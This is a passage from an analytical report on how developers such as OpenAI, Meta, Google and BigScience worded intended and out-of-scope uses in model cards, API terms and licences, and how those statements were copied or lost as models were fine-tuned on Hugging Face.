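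Most of the researchers who analysed the medical use worked at Google. One of them, Aakanksha Chowdhery, was also the first author of the paper on PaLM, the underlying model. The researchers published their unfavourable findings along with the favourable ones.

Their results do not automatically apply to later models. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, which Google built on PaLM 2 and fine-tuned more extensively on medical questions. Because the base model and the method of adapting it were both new, the researchers had to start the evaluation over.

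### The PaLM API

Google opened its models to outside developers in 2023 through the PaLM API. The *PaLM API and MakerSuite Additional Terms of Service*, dated 10 May 2023, allowed only testing and prototyping. Google issued a new version on 28 August.

| Subject | Terms of 10 May | Terms of 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public preview | Limited general availability |
| Production use | Prohibited | Allowed |
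| Medicine | Users told not to rely on the API for medical advice | No use in clinical practice, for medical advice or where a medical device regulator has oversight |
| Young people | No services directed to children | No services that under-18s are likely to use |
| Google's review of apps with weaker safety settings | To begin after the preview | To begin after limited general availability |

The May terms resemble the OPT card in that both exclude production use for any task. Within 110 days, Google had replaced that exclusion with narrower ones for medicine and for young users. That order makes sense if Google used the preview to learn where the risks were. The terms do not include what it learned, any test results, or a reference to a model card, so developers could see that production use had become acceptable but not why.

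The last row of the table is less reassuring. In May, Google planned to review applications with weaker safety settings after the preview. When the preview ended, it allowed production use but postponed the review to the next stage. Developers could therefore launch such applications before the review process existed, although Google told them to lower the settings only where necessary and appropriate.

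The medical rule is stronger than a warning on a model card because Google ran the service and customers had to accept the terms to use it. The rule also fits the findings of Singhal and colleagues, who had reported in July that models of this kind were not ready for clinical use. Google barred customers from using the API for that purpose in August, but it did not cite the study, and its lawyers may have been thinking only of medical device regulation.

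### Strangers and colleagues

Meta would have no direct contact with most of the OPT card's readers, so they had to learn about the model's faults from the documents. Only the licence and their own caution kept them from using the model for excluded purposes. But hundreds of institutions could also check Meta's judgement. A university that doubted the toxicity results, for example, could run the same prompts, try others and publish conflicting findings without Meta's permission.

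At Google, the people who knew PaLM best could talk to those who wanted to use it, or join their project, as Chowdhery did. They could explain far more in conversation than in two fields on a model card. A manager could also stop an internal project more easily than Meta could recover a downloaded file. Outsiders had to rely on what Google published. When Zhang and colleagues compared OPT's toxicity with PaLM's, they used Google's test procedure and presumably took the PaLM figures from Google's paper, since they could not run the model.

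Singhal and colleagues reduced this dependence by using blind ratings and mostly public sets of questions, which other researchers could put to other models. But the ratings covered only 140 questions, and nobody outside Google could test whether a different wording would make PaLM give a dangerous answer. Google's researchers were also assessing their own employer's technology. They were frank about its failures here, but readers cannot know about any internal analysis that Google did not publish.

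As at Google, the people who deployed BlenderBot 3 were colleagues of those who had written its model card, and they decided for themselves that a public demonstration counted as research. But Meta also released the chatbot's weights, on the same terms as OPT's, along with its code and later some of its conversations. Outsiders who had no say in the launch could therefore examine the model afterwards and judge whether Meta's safeguards had been adequate.

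## What the use statements say: prohibitions, known defects or uncertainty

In 2022, Meta excluded production use of OPT-175B. For GPT-2, OpenAI warned of a fault: the model could not tell fact from fiction. A company building a product on GPT-2 could work around that fault by having an editor check every sentence, but only Meta could change the rule against using OPT-175B in production.

OpenAI and Meta wrote five kinds of sentence about use and behaviour: prohibitions, known defects, conditions to meet before deployment, forecasts of likely use, and admissions that nobody can predict what the model will do. The table gives short examples. The GPT-2 wording comes from Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, which quotes the card. The GPT-3 examples come from the InstructGPT card, where OpenAI restated GPT-3's limitations. The table omits PaLM because the wording of Google's card is unconfirmed.

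| Kind of sentence | Example | What would show it false | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | OPT: "not released for production use" | Nothing, since it is a rule; tests could only refute the reason for it | Meta |
| Known defect | GPT-2: "do not distinguish fact from fiction" | A test in which the model reliably separated true statements from false ones | Anyone who repairs the model or adds a check |
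| Condition to meet first | GPT-2: "unless the deployers first carry out a study" | Nothing; evidence that such studies miss most problems would weaken the case for it | The deployer, by doing the study |
| Condition to meet first | GPT-3: "We review all use cases" | A product that launched without review | OpenAI, by approving the product |
| Forecast of likely use | GPT-2: "we believe are likely" | Few or no products of that kind | Nobody, since it sets no limit |
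| Admission of unpredictability | GPT-3: "very limited" | A method that correctly forecasts behaviour on untested inputs | Any researcher who finds such a method |

Several entries give a reason for a rule, and the rule can still apply after the reason no longer does. If a company fine-tuned OPT-175B until it gave unsafe replies no more often than a human agent, it would remove one of the shortcomings Meta cited for excluding commercial use, but the exclusion would apply until Meta withdrew it. By contrast, a company whose editors check everything GPT-2 writes has dealt with OpenAI's reason for not supporting uses that require true text, and does not need OpenAI's permission.

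A developer can also prohibit a use because of what it does not know. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* covered one example, OpenAI's ban on adult content. Only OpenAI could decide when its filters were good enough to relax the ban.

The entries on intended users are harder to classify. OpenAI's "we primarily imagine" is a forecast of who would use GPT-2. Meta's "we primarily target researchers" is an aim, which became a rule only when Meta's staff began using it to sort applications. Outsiders can see whether a forecast was right, but they can seldom find out whether a developer really had a different aim from the one it stated, which is the only way a stated aim can be false.

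### Uncertainty outside the use section

In the limitations section of the InstructGPT card, OpenAI called the capacity to interpret or predict GPT-3's behaviour "very limited", a problem it said was common to most deep learning systems. It also wrote that InstructGPT's training might have reduced many of GPT-3's limitations, but did not say whether predictability was one of them.

Two other remarks in the same section are easier to act on. OpenAI told users to expect reasonable outputs only for inputs similar to the training data, and reported that GPT-3's scores on standard benchmarks varied much more than people's did. A customer could collect the strangest requests its users were likely to send and test them before launch. Checking whether those requests resembled the training data would have been harder, because that data included an expanded version of WebText, the collection used to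 train GPT-2, and Hugging Face notes that OpenAI never released the original WebText.

The "Model Use" section of the InstructGPT card does point readers to the admission, since OpenAI gave the limitations "described below" as one reason for its access rules. The GPT-2 card's use section doesn't point to the doubts that OpenAI recorded elsewhere. In the body of the OPT paper, Meta wrote that its tests "may not fully characterize the complete limitations of these models". In the card, it listed bias, safety, hallucination and a lack of variety in the output, and wrote that OPT was not immune from "the plethora of issues" in modern language models. Someone who read only the card would think Meta knew what was wrong with the model and had not fixed it.

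The use sections of the GPT-2 and OPT cards instead specify a category of user. Designating a model "for researchers" can be a sensible response to ignorance about its behaviour, because studying unmeasured models is part of a researcher's job. But a hospital's software team learns from this only that the developer had other users in mind, not that nobody has measured how often the model gets a dose wrong. The category also protects fewer people than it seems to. A psychologist who asks 200 students to talk to a GPT-2 chatbot is a researcher, but the students encounter the same untested behaviour that customers would.

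In the InstructGPT model card, OpenAI instead welcomed users who "may not have AI development experience", while acknowledging that it could barely predict the underlying model. It evidently now relied on its own review of products, rather than users' expertise, to protect the public. Reviewing products is a more demanding response to the uncertainty than naming an audience, provided the reviewers know what to look for.

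### What developers said at the time

The participants in the October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 came from OpenAI, Stanford University and other universities. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it, so readers cannot attribute any particular remark to OpenAI. Two of the four people who wrote the summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, worked on it while employed at OpenAI.

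The participants also discussed GPT-3's biases. One thought it especially difficult to reduce bias by changing the training data of a system with so many uses, because researchers usually analyse bias for a particular use. The same difficulty applies to the bias study OpenAI had asked GPT-2's deployers to do, since OpenAI could not do it for them without knowing the use, although it could have supplied a method.

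Some participants still said developers should avoid certain applications because of the limits of existing techniques. They contrasted managing a suicide hotline with finding simple patterns in text, which is fairly easy to do safely. This judgment didn't require a measurement of GPT-3's failure rate with suicidal callers. The InstructGPT card, fifteen months later, has no list of such uses. The workshop's open research questions included what tests could qualify a model as safe or unsafe "for use in particular contexts".

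The clearest account of why prediction was difficult came from Anthropic, an AI company whose staff included several people who had worked on GPT-3. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, started from something developers could predict very well. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. The curve is a power law, which for computing power C has the form

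loss = k × C^(−a)

where k and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If a were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would reduce the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it by 11% again. A company can therefore estimate what a larger training run will buy before paying for it.

The curve does not show which tasks the larger model will be able to do. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can jump while the average hardly moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

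Those figures may make the improvement seem more surprising than it was, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently, per-digit accuracies of 20%, 43% and 93% would make about 0.8%, 8% and 80% of whole answers correct. More gradual progress on digits could therefore look like a sudden jump in whole answers, and a developer who tracked per-digit accuracy might have predicted it. But the developer would first have had to think of tracking arithmetic, and developers can't track every task that users might try.

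Ganguli and colleagues also asked models of increasing size to predict, from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who would reoffend, though they thought no language model should ever do this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the prompt mentioned race, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. When the prompt left race out, the ratio was 1.5. The researchers warn that such records contain many errors and biases, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a real court.

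The experiment shows how a prohibition in a model card differs from a known defect. Any developer could have put criminal sentencing out of scope on the day of release, without running a test, because the objection to that use does not depend on the score. But a developer could report the ratio of 2.21 as a known defect only after someone had thought of the task and found data for it. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that large models had many other undiscovered abilities of this kind, with less obvious harms.

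The paper appeared in February 2022, a month after the InstructGPT card and before Google announced PaLM and Meta announced OPT. Meta's researchers knew of similar work, since they mention evidence that capabilities can change suddenly at sizes far below 175 billion parameters. They used this evidence to argue for releasing models of several sizes to researchers, but did not warn about such changes in OPT's card.

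### A record of uncertainty

Developers may have used the use statements to record what they knew and admit what was uncertain. OpenAI's conduct with GPT-2 partly supports this explanation. OpenAI added a result to the model card after running its bias probes, and it acknowledged in its post on the final release that "we cannot be aware of all threats". A developer who left unknown risks out of the use section can also fit this explanation, because Mitchell and colleagues had asked developers to record those risks under Ethical Considerations.

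If recording uncertainty had been the main purpose, though, the use statements should contain more of it. The only admission in the table comes from a limitations section. OpenAI left its finding about Bangla out of GPT-2's card, and Meta left the incompleteness of its tests out of OPT's. This explanation also fits the forecasts poorly. "Games, chat bots, and amusing generations" is a list of things people might enjoy, and OpenAI expressed no doubt about how well the model would do at any of them.

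### A transfer of responsibility

A less generous explanation is that the statements shifted the work, and perhaps the blame, to whoever used the model next. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

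One engineer built machine translation demonstrations from ready-made parts. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because others had written it, and he did not test his translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to understand the problem. He said the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. His description of the risk, that a translation "can be biased", was as general as many model card warnings. An academic who worked on optimising models had no concerns about his project beyond the general ways people can abuse machine learning.

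Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, modularity "fractures the knowledge" a person would need in order to feel responsible. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-2's deployers to do the whole bias study, which required knowing about both the training text and the users. A chatbot's maker knew who would talk to it but could not read the training text, and OpenAI had the text but did not know the chatbot's users.

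The pattern predates these language models and extends beyond the participants in that study. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers of autonomous systems were committed to preventing harm but ultimately left responsibility with their users. One respondent, who worked on health care, felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, which suggests that closeness to the person at risk affects whether developers feel responsible.

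This explanation fits GPT-2's condition well but fits OpenAI's review of GPT-3 products badly, because the review was work that OpenAI could have left to customers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) ranks bare warnings below practical, contractual and technical controls on its scale for judging how organisations handle inappropriate uses. By that standard, GPT-2's condition is a warning and the GPT-3 review is a control. Meta also kept the decision to itself. It told everyone outside the company not to deploy OPT, with no exception for a start-up that completed a study first.

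OpenAI and Meta did not assign legal liability in any of the sentences in the table, either. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that all the AI product terms of service it examined made users liable for outputs as well as inputs, with no guidance on how to control the outputs. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) likewise describes companies shifting accountability to users. Compared with such clauses, OpenAI's advice to first study bias looks more like a recommendation from one engineer to another.

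Widder and Nafus caution against reading bad faith into this. They write that the translation engineer's comments "felt like statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory". They also regard model cards as an attempt to bring harms back within developers' scope, but ordinary software practice works against this. A card can therefore pass responsibility on even if its author wanted the opposite.

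### An answer to a form

Developers may also have filled in the fields because the template had them. Some of Meta's documentation for OPT looks as if it was written this way. The datasheet for the training data has two questions about whether the data relate to people. Meta answered one by saying that some documents do, such as news articles. It answered the other "No", which let it skip the questions about whether those people had consented. In the model card, Meta answered Mitchell and colleagues' three prompts on use in order, in a sentence or two each.

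Chae and colleagues converted the text of their 500 cards into numerical form and grouped similar cards. Several groups corresponded to particular developers, a further sign of company habit. The researchers concluded that disclosure is neither driven by demand nor converging on a common standard. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* gives a language model written instructions for the entries on intended users and out-of-scope uses, so these fields can now be filled with fluent text even if no one has decided how the model should be used.

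Habit does not explain well why developers departed from the template in places. OpenAI replaced the template's three prompts with two paragraphs on access in the InstructGPT card, and gave a forecast in place of intentions in the GPT-2 card. Convention can explain why OPT's card has an entry saying the model was not for production use, but the decision behind that entry had another source, since Meta's lawyers put the same limit in the licence and its staff made applicants wait in a queue.

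### An attempt to set a norm

In February 2019, OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", which makes most sense if other developers are watching. Participants in the 2020 workshop widely agreed that developers at the frontier should use their position to set norms. They thought these developers had little time to do so, because others might reproduce a leading developer's results within six to nine months. Ganguli and colleagues later wrote that no standards for safe deployment existed and named model cards among the important steps towards them.

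OpenAI linked GPT-2's card directly to this ambition. Its post on the final release listed publishing the card as one of its responses under the heading "We need standards for studying bias". The advice to study bias before deployment reads naturally as a proposed professional habit. This reading would also explain the weak phrase "we do not recommend", since a norm between developers has to work without punishment.

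OpenAI gave developers no way to tell when a bias study was complete. This explanation also doesn't cover the forecasts, because predicting that people will make chatbots doesn't require them to do anything.

It is also unclear who followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's August 2019 timeline of the GPT-2 release includes researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar model called GROVER and withheld the large versions. They did so in May, three months before GPT-2's card came out. If they were following a norm, it was about withholding large models and could not have come from the card. Meta's 2022 OPT card, like OpenAI's, names researchers as users, but both companies used the same template, and Meta's paper criticises the restricted access that OpenAI had by then adopted.

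### What the public record cannot show

The sentence about bias studies in GPT-2's card fits all four explanations. OpenAI did not know how biased a given product would be, and the sentence left deployers to find out. It also filled a field in the template and described a practice OpenAI wanted to encourage. These motives can coexist, and different people may have held them. A researcher might write such a line to admit ignorance, and a lawyer might approve it because it makes someone else responsible for the next step.

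The published cards do not show who drafted the use sections, what stronger wording anyone proposed, or why it was dropped. Internal drafts with comments could answer some of these questions. For example, the exclusion of deployment in OPT's card would look more like a scientific judgement if the researchers had insisted on it after seeing the toxicity results, and less like one if the legal department had struck out an earlier sentence permitting deployment with safeguards.

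Interviews would help less here than they did for Widder and Nafus, who spoke to people about work they were still doing. Anyone who wrote a use statement in 2019 has since seen millions of people use language models, and would struggle to recall reliably what they expected at the time.

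## What happened to use statements when models were copied and fine-tuned

OpenAI published its card for GPT-2 beside the model's code. People who get GPT-2 from Hugging Face see a different card, because Hugging Face's staff wrote new cards for the platform. They quoted OpenAI's entries on use word for word but chose which entries to include and which headings to put above them. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT-2 and uploaded the result then had to make the same choices.

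### New headings over OpenAI's text

In an early card for the smallest GPT-2, the section "Intended uses & limitations" opens with suggestions to generate text with the model or fine-tune it. The card omits OpenAI's remark that it mainly imagined researchers using the model. It keeps both of OpenAI's out-of-scope entries but places them after the code samples, under "Limitations and bias", following a remark about unfiltered internet text in the training data. A developer who reads the entries there learns that the model has faults, but may not notice that OpenAI had declined to support some uses because of those faults.

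Hugging Face's card for GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, restores the missing entries under three new headings. Its card for GPT-2 Medium, the 355-million-parameter version, uses the same headings.

| OpenAI's text | Early card for the smallest GPT-2 | Cards for GPT-2 Medium and XL |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and practitioners as the primary users | Left out | "Direct Use" |
| Writing aids, fiction, games and chat bots as likely uses | Left out | "Downstream Use" |
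| No support for uses that need true text; study bias before deployment | "Limitations and bias" | "Misuse and Out-of-scope Use" |
| Doubt about which tests could reveal what the model can do | Left out | Left out |

"Direct use" usually means running a model as it is, and "downstream use" means building something on it. OpenAI had instead divided the uses into those it mainly intended and those it merely expected. Poetry appears under "Downstream Use", although someone who types the first line of a poem into GPT-2 is using it directly, and research appears under "Direct Use", even when it involves fine-tuning GPT-2 to study its biases, which is downstream work.

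OpenAI's forecast of likely uses became a description of what people build on the model. The quotation still includes the words "we believe are likely", so a careful reader can tell that it was a forecast, but someone who skims the headings will probably take chat bots and games for approved products.

The word "Misuse" also changed the meaning, because a chatbot maker who skips a bias study is careless, not malicious. The XL card includes a warning about malicious use, taken from OpenAI's post on the final release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Hugging Face's staff put the warning under "Risks and Limitations" rather than "Misuse". They left it out of the GPT-2 Medium card, although a smaller model takes less compute to fine-tune.

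The most serious omission from the Hugging Face cards was OpenAI's admission that it did not know how to test the model properly. Readers can find it only by following a link to the original. In the new cards, Hugging Face's staff instead confidently predicted that bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model". On the GPT-2 Medium card, the evidence beside this sentence is ten short continuations, five about a man's job and five about a woman's. The man's jobs include security guard and salesman, the woman's include social worker and barista, and both lists include cleaner. The staff reported no test of a fine-tuned version. It is sensible to assume that a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's biases until somebody checks, but how much bias remains will depend on the new training data.

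The July 2026 copy of the GPT-2 Medium card lists 509,871 downloads in the previous month, so people were evidently still using the model seven years after its release. The count does not measure how many people used the model or read its card. The page includes code that fetches the model by name, and a company's automated tests can run such code many times a day without anyone opening the page.

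Hugging Face's staff also wrote cards for other developers' models. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found at least four such cards among the 50 they sampled from the platform. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* had to drop "disclaimer" from its search terms, partly because so many cards used the word to announce that Hugging Face's team had written the text. Staff can quote the intended uses a developer has stated, but if the developer never stated any, they can only guess.

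### What fine-tuned models inherited

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. On average, a model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of the derived models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that the fine-tuning software wrote at least part of the text.

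*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports instead that cards for derived models often extend the parent's card. Both descriptions can be true, because that study looked for long, detailed cards among the 1,000 top models, whereas Laufer and colleagues included everything people had uploaded. A well-known company's fine-tuned model may keep the parent's text and add to it, while a student's weekend project may have only a few lines from a training tool.

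A shorter card may still have its use statement, and Laufer and colleagues did not measure that section separately. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write recipes might reasonably link to the parent's card and add two sentences about recipes. Readers may then have to follow several links to find the original use statement. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. If each developer had an 80% chance of passing on a particular warning (an invented figure), the warning would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the fifth generation.

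Some developers pass a warning on, usually in general terms. *What's documented in AI?* quotes the card of a model built on BERT, an earlier Google language model, where the developers warn that the new model "may have the same biases" as the original. A reader then knows to look at the original model's biases, but not whether the further training reduced or worsened them.

The card for KoboldAI's OPT-13B-Nerys-v2, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter OPT model, shows how little of the original documentation may remain. According to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, the card refers to "known problems with NLP technology" (natural language processing) and lists gender, profession, race and religion as possible sources of bias. That warning would fit almost any language model. A link to the toxicity rates and stereotype scores Meta had published for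 the largest OPT model would have been more useful. The study does not record whether KoboldAI repeated Meta's exclusion of production use, but leaving out the exclusion would not have lifted it, because Meta's licence also applied to modified versions.

A fine-tuned model's card can also be more specific than its parent's. *What's documented in AI?* includes generating tweets about Indian politics as an example of a stated purpose, which the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have listed. A reader can learn from this statement what the model produces, but not whether the tweets have to be true or whether anyone should label them as synthetic. OpenAI had raised both issues for GPT-2.

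Licence labels give clearer evidence of contradiction. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some child models carried the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, although their parents were under a Creative Commons licence that bars it. A developer who looked only at the child's page could conclude that a commercial product was permitted when the parent's owner had prohibited it.

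Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness might explain many cases just as well, because the uploader chooses the label and may never have looked at the parent model's label. The label stayed the same in the other 85% of cases, so restrictions usually survived at least in name.

Some models have no listed parent whose use statement they could inherit. Chae and colleagues point out that developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgements of which answer is better, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Users then cannot tell where the new model's refusal behaviour came from. They propose a "safety card" on which developers would name such influences. Readers would then know which earlier cards to consult, but would still have to work out which exclusions applied to the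 new model.

### The same words on many cards

Copying got in the way of the analysis in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*. A keyword search of popular Hugging Face models first flagged 656 cards. The researchers then tightened the keywords and grouped identical or nearly identical passages, which left 281 groups. They took one document from each group, added documents from GitHub and removed irrelevant ones, leaving 265.

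The coded sample contained 87 out-of-scope statements. About 46 excluded critical tasks, such as making decisions about employment or education, or producing factual content, and about 27 concerned deployment. Some developers wrote that their model was "not trained to provide factual or true representations of people or events", which is close to OpenAI's position on GPT-2. Meta described its translation model NLLB-200 as a research model "not released for production deployment", almost the same wording as in its OPT card.

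The researchers removed duplicates before coding, so an exclusion that appeared on 50 cards could count once. The 87 statements therefore show the variety of exclusions better than their frequency. The sample also contained only documents that mentioned ethical matters, so it cannot show what share of all developers wrote an exclusion.

In 21 documents, the researchers found a sentence saying that "significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models", with references to two papers from 2021. The same sentence is in Hugging Face's cards for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL. It cannot have come from OpenAI's 2019 card, because it cites papers from 2021. Somebody other than the model's developer added it later. The sentence is accurate but contains no information about any of the 21 models.

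Advice to downstream developers had also become routine. The researchers counted 108 suggestions for reducing risk, and the most common, at nearly 30%, was to assess the risks of one's own use. This resembles OpenAI's condition that deployers of GPT-2 first study bias. Only about a third of the developers who gave advice offered concrete steps, such as filtering the model's input or output.

### What the counts can still show

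Several teams have counted how often developers fill in the relevant fields. They used different samples and looked for different things.

| Study | Cards from | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 2022 | 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies | 32% covered out-of-scope uses |
| *What's documented in AI?* | October 2022 | 32,111 Hugging Face cards | 17.4% had a section on limitations |
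| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 2025 or earlier | 100 Hugging Face cards | Roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded open models | 75.2% had safety-specific fields |

Bhat and colleagues turned the 2019 proposal into 22 yes-or-no questions. They had first tried to judge how well each document covered a topic, but different readers gave different answers. The 32% therefore includes every document that mentioned an unsuitable use, however vaguely. Developers described intended uses more often, in over half of the documents. Hugging Face labels every model's introductory page a "model card", but its pages contained about as much of the recommended information as GitHub pages whose developers never mentioned model cards.

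*What's documented in AI?* used software to sort the text of all 32,111 cards. Developers filled in the limitations section for 39% of the 100 most-downloaded models, more than twice the overall rate. Among cards with a section on uses, 8.1% discussed misapplications, compared with 44.6% in the top 100. The share of cards with a limitations section fell as the platform grew.

These figures are from 2022, when Hugging Face was much smaller. It had 74,970 models that October, and Laufer and colleagues counted about 25 times as many in 2025. Even if all 32,111 cards had survived unchanged, they would make up less than 3% of the 1.25 million cards that existed by then. The older counts are good evidence of how developers first adopted the format, but they cannot show how often developers exclude a use today.

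In the newer counts, the share of models with a card rose from 43% in 2022 to 67% in 2025, but software may have written much of the added text. In 2022, two automated training tools had already produced about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Automation is welcome for carbon estimates because the software can measure what it reports, but it has no comparable way to measure what a developer intends.

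Popular models also make the documentation of other models look better than it is. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85% of the top 500, while *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which only 32% specified a licence and 18% reported on bias. *Learning From the Best* cites another study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Popularity seems to distinguish serious releases from abandoned uploads. Within Chae and colleagues' top 500, however, downloads were almost unrelated to the amount of safety text, so popularity doesn't seem to show which developers were careful.

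### Attempts to improve cards

Bhat and colleagues suspected that developers treated the model card as an afterthought, so they built a tool, DocML, to help them write it as they worked. It adds a panel to the notebook program in which many data scientists write code. The panel lists the card's sections, explains each one when the user points to it, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card.

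In a test of DocML with 16 data scientists, half used DocML and half used the ordinary notebook. Everyone received an incomplete model card containing three errors. In the first of two 20-minute tasks, they chose between two models and improved the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card. Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the other group did.

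Even if the tool made no difference, all three would have ended up in the DocML group by chance about one time in ten. The tool also did not make the cards more accurate. Its users corrected nine of the 24 errors in their copies, and the other group corrected ten. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory was a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about the model card proposal. The result is still encouraging for use statements, because the tool prompts the person who knows what the model is for.

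The other experiment started from finished models. For *What's documented in AI?*, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose pages they did not change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%.

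The researchers thought the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear rise in downloads would be weak evidence about whether use statements constrain anyone. If a hospital reads that a model is unsuitable for diagnosis and chooses another, the first model loses a download. A good card might deter 10 such users and attract 20 for whom the model is suitable, and the total would show only the net gain of 10.

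Most of the other studies counted what developers wrote or copied, and did not follow the people who read it. The DocML experiment came closest to studying readers, since its participants had to choose between two models, but Bhat and colleagues were studying how people write cards. In a similar experiment on readers, researchers could give product teams a task that one model's card excludes, show the exclusion to only half the teams, and count how many in each half choose that model.

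## Where limits on use are set now: licences, usage policies, system cards and EU law

A company that builds a product on a language model now has to check several documents for limits on the model's use. The prohibitions are in a licence or the developer's usage policy, and the results of safety tests are in a system card. In the European Union, the developer may also have to give the company a description of the tasks it intended the model to perform. Many models still have a model card, but Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that a card is not an enforceable contract, and that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to it. Listing a use as out of scope in a model card therefore has less force than prohibiting it in a licence or usage policy.

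### Licences that restrict behaviour

A behavioural-use licence lets people use a model provided they don't use it for certain purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed such licences to make conditions on use legally enforceable. BigScience, an international research collaboration, adopted one for its language model BLOOM in May 2022.

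Meta had excluded all commercial use of OPT, but the *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (BigScience, 2022) allowed commercial use and set 13 restrictions instead, including on medical advice, harassment, impersonation, fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and text for use in law enforcement or asylum cases. A start-up could therefore sell a tool that uses BLOOM to summarise contracts, but could not offer patients a free BLOOM chatbot that interprets their blood tests.

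BigScience wrote that it based some of the use restrictions in BLOOM's licence on the model's cards. In the copy of the card on AlphaNeural, BigScience gives the model's purpose as public research on language models, and the out-of-scope section refers readers to the licence's list of restrictions. The licence does not limit use to research, so the stated purpose is not binding, but anyone who accepts the licence agrees to the restrictions.

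The restrictions are also more likely than a card's warnings to reach later users. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a model derived from it must include the same restrictions in their own agreement with users. BigScience counted a model as derived even if its developer had only trained it to imitate BLOOM, using text that BLOOM generated. Removing a warning from a model card usually breaks no terms, but uploading a fine-tuned BLOOM under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, breaks a term of BLOOM's licence.

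A binding rule has to be worded more carefully than a warning, because it can prohibit harmless uses. BigScience prohibited people from publishing text generated by BLOOM without disclosing that a machine had written it. yjernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, and a researcher objected that the rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Labelling the text as machine-written would presumably stop it from looking ordinary, even in an experiment that deceived nobody.

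Behavioural licences spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that used them at the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) later examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It reports that 12.1% had behavioural licences and 61.5% had open-source ones. If these are shares of the licensed models, as the second figure requires, about 79,000 models had behavioural restrictions. The earlier study had put the share of behavioural licences at over 20%, so their number seems to have grown while their share fell and that of open-source licences rose, unless the two studies counted differently.

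The researchers also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from 10 fixed clauses and 15 optional ones. Developers created 308 licences there in 14 months, and chose the research-only type most often. Research-only terms, which Meta used for OPT, evidently still appeal to people who release smaller projects.

Meta moved towards BigScience's approach with its Llama models. Under the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for a list of purposes that begins with violence, terrorism and the exploitation of children. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with the same prohibitions, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow it. Both policies give a web address for the most recent copy, so a company should check that page as well as the file it downloaded.

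### Enforcing a licence on downloaded weights

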